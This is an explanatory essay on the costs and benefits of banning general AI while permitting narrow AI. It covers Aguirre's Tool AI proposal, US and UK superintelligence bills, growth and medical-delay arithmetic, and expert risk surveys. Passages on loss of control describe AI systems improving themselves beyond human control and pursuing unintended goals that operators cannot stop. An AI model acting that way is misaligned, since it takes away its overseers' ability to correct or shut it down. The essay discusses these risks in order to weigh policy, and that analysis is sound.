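# Costs and benefits of allowing only narrow AI: what is given up and what risk is removed

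## What a narrow-only policy is and how to weigh it

A narrow-only policy permits artificial intelligence (AI) for particular tasks and forbids AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. The ban can be permanent, last a set number of years, or last until developers meet some standard of safety. People who favour such a policy fear that the broader systems could cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. The policy gives up whatever those systems would have delivered in medicine, science and economic growth. The case for it depends on how much benefit it gives up, how much danger it removes, and how much benefit a person would give up for a given reduction in danger.

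### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI is a system that its makers build for one task or field and restrict to it. For example, AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence far faster than a laboratory can determine it, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter. A narrow system may still be better at its task than any human.

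General AI can do most intellectual work at or above human level. For example, a single system could review a contract, repair a company's software and design a drug trial, each about as well as a trained professional. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already handle this range of tasks, but people disagree about whether they perform at human level.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. For example, a superintelligent system could do everything a large pharmaceutical company does, from the chemistry to the negotiations with regulators, but better and much faster.

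The border between narrow and general AI is blurry. A program that reads chest scans is clearly narrow. A program that reads the scans, takes the patient's history, searches the literature and proposes a treatment stays within medicine, but it needs many of the same capabilities as a general system. Where a law draws the line therefore affects both how much benefit is given up and how much risk is removed.

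### Aguirre's test and the case for tools

Breadth alone may also be the wrong thing to regulate. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies), argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies where three properties meet, each to a high degree: autonomy (the system acts without people directing it), generality (it can handle many kinds of task and adjust to new ones) and intelligence (it does mental work well). In his view, this combination is what makes humans so effective, so a machine that had it could replace people wholesale. He also expects such a machine to have every incentive to keep improving itself until nobody could control it. That last claim is about systems nobody has yet observed, and much of the disagreement over AI risk is about whether to accept it.

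He worries little about systems with only one of the properties. Chapter 9 of Keep The Future Human, *Engineering the future*, gives three examples: an auction-bidding bot (autonomous, but neither general nor very capable), a small language model (general, but weak and passive) and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and does nothing else. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he would allow them under careful management. He would forbid systems that combine all three at or above top human level.

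Aguirre wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI instead. Biologists and chemists would stay in charge of curing diseases, with much better instruments. People would make the key decisions, and wherever a system acts by itself, its developer would have to supply a guarantee that states the probability of failure and gives a reason to believe it, as engineers do for other machines that can kill people. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can eventually provide some of these guarantees, for instance that a human can always shut a system down, but today programmers can prove only simple facts about quite short programs. To enforce the limits, he would cap the computing power used to train and run AI, which he thinks is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He would also impose strict legal liability on anyone who combines all three properties.

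Aguirre thus permits more than a narrow-only policy would. His rule allows general "oracles" that answer questions without acting, and general systems at human level but not above it. His judgment that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" applies to this looser rule, and he doesn't quantify the loss. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost".

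Aguirre accepts this loss because almost everyone would still get the benefits of general AI later if humanity waited until it could build it safely, whereas nobody would if humanity rushed and failed. The argument is strong, but "almost everyone" leaves out the people who die during the wait, and a longer wait means more of them. It also depends on no other disaster striking in the meantime and nobody else rushing ahead. The narrow tools can also do harm. Aguirre mentions chemical weapons, mass fraud and manipulation, and his answer to whether society can manage all this is "a clear...maybe".

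### Three forms of the policy

How long the prohibition lasts changes the sum more than almost anything else about it.

A permanent ban gives up more than any other form of narrow-only policy, because people now alive and everyone after them lose whatever narrow AI can't supply. That loss grows for as long as the ban holds, and the ban also keeps the danger away for that long.

A ban for a fixed time mostly delays things. Under a ten-year ban, a cure that general AI would have produced in 2035 arrives in 2045, and the patients who miss it altogether are those who die in between. It's harder to say what such a ban buys. If researchers use the decade to learn how to control general AI, the probability of catastrophe falls. If they don't, the same gamble takes place ten years later, and the ban has postponed the risk without shrinking it. (Ten more years of life before a catastrophe are still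 worth something to the people who get them.)

A ban that lasts until developers meet a safety condition has no known length, so we have to estimate what it gives up by averaging over the possible lengths. Suppose the condition could take 5, 10 or 30 years to meet, all equally likely. The average is 15 years, more than the middle case of 10, because the 30-year case raises it. If there's some chance that nobody can ever meet the condition, there's the same chance that the ban is permanent. The advantage of this kind of ban is that its end is tied to safety, which is what people care about. That advantage depends on how well the condition measures safety and withstands pressure from firms that want officials to declare it met.

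### What legislators and others have proposed

The proposals that have attracted the most attention target superintelligence. An open letter in October 2025 called for a conditional prohibition on developing it, to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, according to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

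Some AI companies now accept a milder version of the same idea. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's two leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Fixed-time proposals are rarer. The nearest recent example is small and voluntary. On the same day, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a delay of at least six weeks in the initial training of his company's next model.

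In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have combined two of the forms in one bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on "advanced" AI, which, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, means systems trained with 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) or more computing operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. These conditions are administrative, so the department could meet them before anyone has learned how to make general AI safe, although its rules might then require evidence of safety before a system is approved. The threshold is also based on training computation rather than breadth of ability, so it could cover a very large narrow system and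 miss an efficient general one.

Reports differ on when the sponsors introduced the bill. MeriTalk gives 3 September 2026, but on that day Sanders's Senate office only announced "forthcoming" legislation, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors used the words "today introduced" in a release dated 23 September.

The definition of superintelligence changed between those two dates, which directly affects how much benefit would be lost under the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary for the first announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording would have covered human-level general AI and brought the bill close to a narrow-only policy. The later release, preserved in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar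 Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

On its face, the ban on superintelligence is looser than a narrow-only policy. General systems below the line could stay legal once the pause ends and the department approves them. Casar stressed that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and said he hoped for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A looser ban gives up less benefit and removes less risk, so estimates of either for one policy don't apply to the other.

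The bill also has a second prohibition, which may cover much less capable systems. It would outlaw any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen notes that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to automate such research. If they are, the bill would forbid systems that people already use. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* offers a milder reading, that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Schlangen opposes the bill, but his reading follows its wording closely, and how much the bill would give up would depend heavily on how a regulator interpreted the list.

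The British bill draws its line differently again. ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, wrote it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it to Parliament on 8 September 2026. The draft in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ in detail from the version Sobel presented, defines superintelligence by power over the state rather than by breadth. The term covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft also bans automated AI research and requires developers to take precautions against improving certain skills, including hacking and manipulation. The offence of developing superintelligence has no time limit, so this is a permanent form of the policy. Developers also can't use as a defence that they intended "to produce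 benefits of any kind". Parliament would weigh the costs and benefits once, when it passed the law, and courts wouldn't reweigh them in each case.

Neither country has adopted a ban. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) reports that both American bills, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee in November. Casar has since floated a "skinny bill" that would deal only with AI that improves itself. On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he will revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January. President Trump is an obstacle, having told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil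 Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In Britain, Sobel's bill is a private members' bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government declined to back the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security.

### How to weigh the policy

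Weighing a narrow-only policy relies mostly on three ideas from economics, and the example of a house with bad wiring can illustrate all three. A family has bought the house and can either move in today or stay in its old flat for another month while an electrician rewires the house.

A month in the new house is worth $1,000 to the family, but $300 of that comes from the garage and garden, which they can already use. Waiting a month therefore costs them $700. Economists call the value of what someone gives up by making a choice the opportunity cost of that choice.

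The electrician estimates a 2 percent chance that the old wiring will one day burn the house down, and a 0.5 percent chance after the repair. A fire would cost $200,000. Since nobody knows whether there will be one, the family uses expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. The repair lowers the chance of losing $200,000 by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth $3,000 on average. By this measure, waiting is clearly the better choice.

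The break-even point is the reduction in risk at which the two sides would be equal. Here it is $700 divided by $200,000, or 0.35 percentage points. If the family is confident that the repair removes more risk than that, it doesn't have to trust the electrician's exact figures.

The same quantities appear in the case of AI. In place of the month in the house there is the benefit that general AI would bring during the ban, which depends on the length of the delay. The garage and garden correspond to the retained share, the fraction of that benefit that narrow AI would deliver anyway. The repair corresponds to the risk removed, meaning the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the policy causes. In symbols, if B is the benefit of having general AI during the ban, s the retained share and L the loss in a catastrophe, then

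break-even risk reduction = (1 − s) × B ÷ L

with B and L in the same unit. Take a ten-year ban and count in years of life. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the delay would cost the average living person half a year of life after allowing for what narrow AI achieves, and that a catastrophe would cost that person 40 years. The break-even reduction is then 0.5 ÷ 40, or 1.25 percentage points. With a retained share so high that the delay cost only a tenth of a year, it would be 0.25 points.

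Waiting also has its own dangers. Suppose the longer drive to work from the old flat adds a 0.1-point chance of an accident as bad as the fire. The family should subtract this from the 1.5 points. The calculation for a ban on general AI should likewise subtract the risk of a pandemic or a nuclear war during the ban, to the extent that general AI would have helped to prevent it.

The easiest mistake is to compare the policy with the wrong alternative. Suppose the family would have had the worst circuits fixed even if it had moved in at once, cutting the chance of fire to 1 percent. Waiting then lowers the risk by half a percentage point, or 0.4 points after allowing for the longer drive. That reduction is worth $800 against a cost of $700, which makes a previously easy decision close.

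A narrow-only policy should be compared with what would happen without it. Companies might delay some models on their own, as Anthropic says it will, and legislators might pass weaker rules. Those steps would remove some of the risk and postpone some of the benefits even without a narrow-only policy. Some risk would also remain under the policy, because narrow systems can still do harm and some developers may break the rule. If the probability of an AI catastrophe were 10 percent without the policy and 4 percent with it, the policy would reduce the risk by six percentage points, and only that reduction should be weighed against the benefits it gives up.

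## How much benefit is lost and how much is only delayed

Under a narrow-only policy, narrow tools still deliver some of the benefits of general AI, others arrive late, and some never reach the people who would have had them. In medicine, the permanent losses fall on patients who die before a delayed cure arrives.

Income works in much the same way. A country that grows rich ten years late still grows rich, but its people never receive the extra income they would have had during those ten years.

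### The retained share

The retained share is the fraction of general AI's benefit that narrow AI would still deliver over the same period. Both benefits include only improvements beyond what would have happened with no new AI, because medicine and the economy would have improved somewhat anyway.

Suppose that average income grows by 2 percent a year without new AI, 3 percent with narrow AI and 5 percent with general AI. (These rates are invented.) After ten years, income stands at 1.22, 1.34 and 1.63 times its starting level. General AI has added 0.41 and narrow AI 0.12, so narrow AI keeps about 30 percent of the extra income in year ten. Other years give other answers:

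| Year | No new AI | Narrow AI | General AI | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.63 | 30% |
| 30 | 1.81 | 2.43 | 4.32 | 25% |
| 50 | 2.69 | 4.38 | 11.47 | 19% |

The share of general AI's benefits that narrow AI retains falls over time because growth compounds, so the faster path pulls further ahead every year. The share would rise if there were only so much to discover. Suppose medicine could cure thirty more diseases, and general AI would cure three a year and narrow AI one. Narrow AI would have cured a third as many after ten years and just as many after thirty. A retained share therefore means little without a stated period, and the right period may differ between income and health.

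The growth example also shows how much of the loss is delay. If the ban ends after ten years and income then grows at 5 percent, income takes almost four more years to reach 1.63 times its starting level, which general AI would have delivered by the time the ban ended. The economy then stays about four years behind, rather than ten, because it kept growing during the ban. It could close that gap if firms adopted the new systems faster than they would have without the ban. People can't recover the income they went without during the ban, which adds up to about 1.4 years of income at the starting level.

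The share of the gain that narrow AI keeps depends heavily on the growth rate for general AI. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, many growth models produce growth of 20 percent a year or more once machines can do every task. At 20 percent, income would be 6.2 times its starting level after ten years, and the same narrow tools would keep only 2.5 percent of the gain, even though they would be exactly as useful as under slower growth. A low share can mean that narrow AI achieves little or that general AI would achieve an enormous amount, and a ban on general AI would give up a great deal only in the second case.

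### Whether narrow tools could do most of the work

Aguirre expects a small loss under a rule that allows some general systems, because people already have general intelligence. Fields such as nuclear physics and medicine have human experts, he argues in Keep The Future Human, so a tool can speed up their work without being able to replace them. He adds that many of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or model scientific data, are already fairly narrow. Engineers can also join several limited components into a larger system that people can still monitor.

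Supporters of narrow AI also often point out that cars, aeroplanes and washing machines are all specialised, and that together they transformed ordinary life. This is good evidence that specialised tools can achieve a lot, but it doesn't show that narrow AI would keep a large share of the benefits of general AI, because nobody knows how much a general machine would have added. Some of these supporters concede that one general system would outperform a collection of narrow ones and might cost less to build.

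Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the best argument for a low share, although they weren't writing about bans. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they dispute the popular idea that AI will benefit people mainly by speeding up research and development. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. They estimate that private and public research together contributed about 0.4 points of that, or a fifth. About half came from capital (more and better equipment for each worker), and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The country also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that most of the value will come from AI that does ordinary work throughout the economy.

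If narrow tools in the growth example help only with research and double its contribution to growth, they add 0.4 percentage points. Income then grows at 2.4 percent a year instead of 3, and the share of the benefit retained in year ten falls from 30 percent to about 12 percent.

But the policy would also allow narrow tools outside research, such as one system that drives lorries, another that checks invoices and a third that picks fruit. The Epoch argument implies a low share only if most jobs are too varied for a collection of such systems, and its evidence on that point comes from research jobs. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, including only one of the five most important. The others needed laboratory skill, special equipment or coordination with colleagues. These are their own judgments, but a nurse's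 or a site manager's work is plausibly at least as varied.

Their measure is also economic output. A cure for a common cancer could be worth far more to patients than it adds to productivity, so with only narrow tools, people might get a small part of the extra income but a larger part of the extra health. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automating research alone would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth, but they doubt that a system could do this without also being able to do most other jobs.

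### One slow step can hold up the rest

Both arguments depend on the steps that nobody manages to automate. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that if a fraction h of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can go at most 1/h times faster. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies it to office and research work. The largest possible speedup is fivefold if a fifth of the work has to stay human, and tenfold if a tenth does. The essay also points out that published estimates of this fraction measure how people spend their time now, which isn't the same as how much human work the job requires.

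Amdahl's law seems to count against narrow AI, because the human experts who supply the generality in Aguirre's account are also the slow step. If narrow tools leave half of the work to people and general AI leaves a tenth, the maximum speed-up is twofold with narrow tools and tenfold with general AI. Measured as the gain over current speed, narrow AI then keeps only a ninth of the possible improvement.

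The conclusion changes when general AI can't speed up the slow step either. Suppose a new drug takes four years of design and laboratory work and six years of trials and approval. Narrow tools halve the first part and save two years. If general AI reduced the first part to almost nothing but didn't shorten trials and approval, it would save almost four years, and narrow AI would keep about half of the benefit. If general AI also cut trials and approval to one year, it would save almost nine years, and narrow AI would keep about 22 percent. For medicine, the share of the benefit that narrow AI keeps depends largely on whether general AI can shorten trials and approval.

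Slow steps also limit the income lost to a ban. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines gradually take over more tasks, while the tasks left to people, which they call "weak links", hold back total output. Growth speeds up in their model, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 percent higher by 2060. In the growth example, by contrast, general AI raises income by a third within ten years. If Jones and Tonetti are closer to the truth, a ten-year ban gives up fairly little income even if the retained share is low.

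Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow change, for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because there are separate limits on how fast methods can be invented, turned into products and adopted by organisations. If they are right, little benefit would be lost during a ten-year ban. Some of the loss would come later, though, because a country that starts adopting a technology ten years late may also finish late.

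### Amodei's forecast for medicine

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the most detailed optimistic forecast. He guesses that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. The likely results he lists include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says the list isn't based on a rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

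The forecast assumes a general system. Amodei describes millions of copies of a model that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks and directs laboratory equipment. He stresses that he means a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, has people or robots run them and invents new methods, not a tool for analysing data.

He also assumes that a shortage of talented researchers holds biology back. By his account, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and researchers could often have made these discoveries much sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doesn't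 expect a hundredfold speedup, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

If Amodei is right, the retained share in medicine is probably low. Without AI, biologists make ten years of progress in ten years. Suppose narrow tools doubled that pace, which would be remarkable. They would add ten years of progress, while general AI would add 40 to 90, so the share would be 11 to 25 percent. But Amodei's best example of AI solving a hard biological problem is AlphaFold, which he describes as a narrow tool. A few more successes on that scale would raise the share, but nobody knows how many such problems there are.

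The weakest part of the forecast is the step from discovery to patient. Amodei allows about a year for a drug to get through the whole process, and notes that regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. He argues that trials are slow mostly because today's drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but doctors still have to recruit patients, and patients' bodies still need time to respond or develop side effects.

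Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats, whose response predicts the human one unusually well. As a result, nearly 84 percent of the final, large trials succeed, compared with an average of about 58 percent for all diseases. Those trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because researchers need enough fractures to compare the groups. They cost between $500 million and $1 billion each, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development. For treatments against ageing, where the outcome is a longer life, the wait could be decades.

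A drug that prevented nearly all fractures would show its effect in a smaller study, which is Amodei's best reply, but the study would still have to wait for fractures to occur in the untreated group. Trials can finish sooner if they measure something that changes early and reliably predicts the outcome, such as bone density. AI can help find such measures, but getting regulators to accept bone density took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque procedure for the delay, rather than any gap in the science.

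Teslo's argument supports a narrow-only policy up to a point. If institutions are the main source of delay, general AI's advantage over narrow AI is smaller than Amodei supposes, and governments could shorten trials during the ban without general AI. In Australia, for example, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that trial sites there can start giving patients a drug in about half the time American sites take.

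### What a day's delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026) uses this figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to describe a world that forgoes superintelligence. *The costs of caution*, an essay that still favours slowing AI down, puts the number at about 150,000. The number of deaths caused by a day's delay must be smaller than either figure, so a ten-year ban would cause fewer than the 620 million deaths that would occur over ten years at the higher rate.

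Some deaths would continue whatever medicine achieved. In Bostrom's simplest model, successful superintelligence lowers everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 percent a year. People that age die mostly from accidents and other external causes. At that rate, a world of eight billion people would still have about 15,000 deaths a day, though Bostrom expects superintelligence to prevent some of these too. Cures also save only the people who get them, and one reader of *The costs of caution* objected that many poor people already die of diseases that doctors know how to cure.

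Bostrom's model also leaves out the time a treatment takes to reach people, because it lowers the death rate on the day of launch. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that systems just short of general AI probably wouldn't reduce deaths quickly, because treatments need extensive trials and then more time to spread around the world. Even if superintelligence could find ways around these obstacles, it could hardly do so in a day.

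Most of the deaths caused by a ban on general AI could come after the ban ends, because treatments take time to test and roll out. Suppose general AI would save nobody for five years, while trials run, and that the share of deaths it prevents would then rise steadily over ten years to half. A ten-year ban would delay this whole schedule by ten years. About 39 million people would die during the ban who would otherwise have been saved, because the treatments would only have begun to spread by then. The rest of the eventual 310 million deaths would come after the ban, while the world went through trials and roll-out ten years late. That total is half of the one calculated from the daily figure.

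Trials and roll-out therefore affect who dies because of the ban and when, but not the eventual total. In this example the total is below 620 million only because general AI never prevents more than half of deaths. Progress during the ban lowers it further. If narrow tools prevented 30 percent of the deaths that general AI would prevent, on the same schedule, the total would fall to about 217 million. It would fall again if governments used the ten years to speed up trials, because treatments would then spread faster once the ban ended.

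These numbers are still enormous, and Aguirre's phrase "a real cost" is a mild description of them. Death counts also give every death equal weight, but preventing a death only postpones it, perhaps by two years for a frail man of 90 and by sixty for a girl of 15, so years of life are a better measure.

*The costs of caution* gives the strongest reason not to reduce the estimated benefits too far. General AI could supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions of top biomedical researchers, compared with the tens of thousands there are now. If people would otherwise have cured cancer in 2200, a few years of clinical trials would barely reduce the benefit. In the discussion below the essay, one participant imagines general AI arriving in 2035 and a cure in 2040, 160 years early. A ten-year ban would give up ten of those years, while a permanent ban would give up all 160.

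Another participant replied that medical AI needn't slow down, since the systems people fear look like chatbots and most medical systems don't. This is the best case for the narrow-only policy in medicine. But someone else pointed out that a narrow system as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 is with language could be extremely dangerous, so a cautious government might restrict some medical tools too.

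Bostrom, who generally favours moving fast, agrees that medical progress without general AI would strengthen the case for waiting. If people became confident that the rate at which ageing weakens them would fall by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because they would be less likely to die during that wait than during ten years at today's death rates. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if general AI is still decades away. If narrow tools could deliver it, people would lose much less from each further year of a ban on general AI.

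### Withdrawing the systems people already use

A strict narrow-only policy might also take away general systems that people use today. That loss would start immediately, and economists can already measure part of it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for a month in return for a payment. The researchers chose each user's payment at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50 for the month. With about 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year, on top of what they pay for the tools. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The increase since March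 came from new users, because the value per user fell slightly.

A minority of users accounts for most of the total value. Half of users would give up the tools for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued them that much, the total would be only about $16 billion. But 12 percent refused even $500. The estimate caps each person's loss at $500, so the true average may be higher. People might also want more than twelve times the monthly amount to go without the tools for a whole year.

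Other features of the survey make it a poor guide to the cost of a ban. Nobody actually gave anything up, and people don't always act on the prices they name in surveys. The question was also about losing every such tool, whereas a narrow-only policy would leave translation programs and could allow new tools limited to writing or coding. More than half of the users surveyed write with AI, and narrow products could presumably replace part of that use. But 83 percent use AI to look for information, and narrow products would be poor substitutes for a system that answers whatever question a person has. The survey also leaves out AI companies' profits and any wider effects, good or bad, such as faster science or the loss of skills.

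The effect on output is less certain. Almost half of the users in the survey use AI at work, but the typical user says it supports only about a tenth of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gains don't yet fully appear in official productivity statistics, and they expect some delay with any technology of this kind. Epoch AI observed in 2025 that programmers had automated much of the coding that research requires, lately with the help of language models, but science as a whole hadn't sped up dramatically.

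Economists disagree about how large the gains from AI will be. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Wells (2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2024 that it is "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from the tasks that AI models were then meant to perform. Brynjolfsson sees the potential for "massive productivity gains". Acemoglu was judging the models of 2024, so his view is weaker evidence about general AI than about the chatbots that a ban would withdraw first.

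Withdrawing today's chatbots would matter most at the beginning. In the growth example, narrow AI adds 1 percent to income in the first year. If losing the chatbots took away 1.5 percent of starting income, people would be worse off than with no new AI at all, and the retained share would be about minus 17 percent. If the same loss continued until year ten, the share that year would be 27 percent instead of 30. The 1.5 percent figure is invented and may well be too high. A government could avoid most of this loss by letting people keep their existing systems and forbidding only more capable ones, but it would have to accept whatever risk the existing systems carry.

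## How much catastrophic risk the policy would remove

In return for the cures and income it gives up, a narrow-only policy lowers the chance of a catastrophe. How far it does so depends on how dangerous general AI would be without the policy (the default risk), what share of that danger the policy blocks, and whether the policy creates any new danger:

risk removed = (default risk from general AI × share blocked) − risk added

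Suppose general AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the policy removes 70 percent of that risk, leaving 3 percent. If the policy also adds one percentage point of new risk, the total is 4 percent, a net reduction of six points. The new risk might come from developers who continue in secret with fewer precautions, or from companies losing the general systems they use to find security holes in their software before criminals do.

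This calculation leaves out the danger of narrow tools, because people would have those tools with or without the policy. Suppose they add two points of risk, bringing the total for all AI to 12. Applying the 70 percent to all 12 points would overstate the benefit, because the policy doesn't reduce the risk from narrow tools. Those tools affect the result only if the ban makes them more dangerous, for instance because investors move their money into stronger ones. That increase would count as added risk.

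### What the policy blocks

A narrow-only policy would mainly protect against loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something people didn't intend and they can't stop it. A program that only predicts protein shapes makes no plans and can't act on the world, so it is hard to see how it could resist its operators. The policy would not remove the risk from general systems built illegally, or from narrow systems that act by themselves in a dangerous field such as hacking.

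The policy does less to prevent deliberate misuse. It blocks general-purpose AI that could guide a novice through every stage of an attack, but it still allows the specialised tools that a trained attacker would want.

AI could also do great damage while obeying its owners. Aguirre argues that a handful of companies with superhuman AI could absorb so much economic activity that most people lose their influence, and that war between major powers becomes more likely when one of them seems close to a decisive military lead. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and concentration of power was one of the two concerns that came up most often. A ban on general AI would remove much of this danger, but governments could still use face recognition and automated censorship to control their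 people.

The 70 percent in the example is an average over these dangers, and invented figures show how it could arise:

| Kind of catastrophe | Default risk (points) | Share blocked | Risk blocked (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Deliberate misuse | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Concentrated power or war | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Total | 10 | 70% | 7.0 |

Someone who expects more trouble from misuse might assign it six points and loss of control only two. The default risk would still be 10 percent, but the policy would block 5.8 points instead of seven. So two people can agree on how dangerous general AI is but disagree about the policy.

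### Estimates of the default risk

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. The figures here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent.

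The spread of the researchers' estimates matters more than the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of them answered 1 percent or less and another quarter answered 25 percent or more. If the policy blocks 70 percent of the default risk and adds one percentage point of new risk, it lowers total risk by 16.5 points when the default risk is 25 percent, but raises it by 0.3 points when the default risk is 1 percent.

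In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 1 in 10. He has explained the figure as a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity and a 20 percent chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. This is one person's judgment, but readers can substitute their own number for either step. Someone who is now certain that such systems will arrive in that time and accepts Ord's second step would put the risk at 20 percent.

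The most useful figures for judging the policy come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was, by 2100, to kill more than 10 percent of the world's population within some five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

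Slow progress roughly resembles a narrow-only policy, so the gap between 2 and 10 percent suggests that keeping AI below human level might remove about 80 percent of the risk. A lasting ban might remove more, because the slow scenario still includes general assistants, and much stronger systems could still arrive after 2030. But a ban could also remove less, because the scenario assumes that AI progresses slowly for everyone, while a law would not slow people who disobey it.

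Rapid progress isn't certain either. If rapid and slow progress are equally likely and the only possibilities, the default risk is 6 percent, and a policy that guaranteed slow progress would lower it by four percentage points, to 2 percent.

If progress is rapid, the panel's experts put the risk at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 2 percent by the end of 2036, so most of the danger would come after a ten-year ban had ended, when only safer general AI could reduce it.

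### Why the estimates disagree

Surveys of AI risk repeatedly report a figure of 10 percent, but often for different questions. AI Impacts asked about humanity's extinction or permanent loss of power, with no end date in its main question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2100. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10 percent chance of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if there are no further safeguards. A disaster of that size could happen without threatening humanity's survival.

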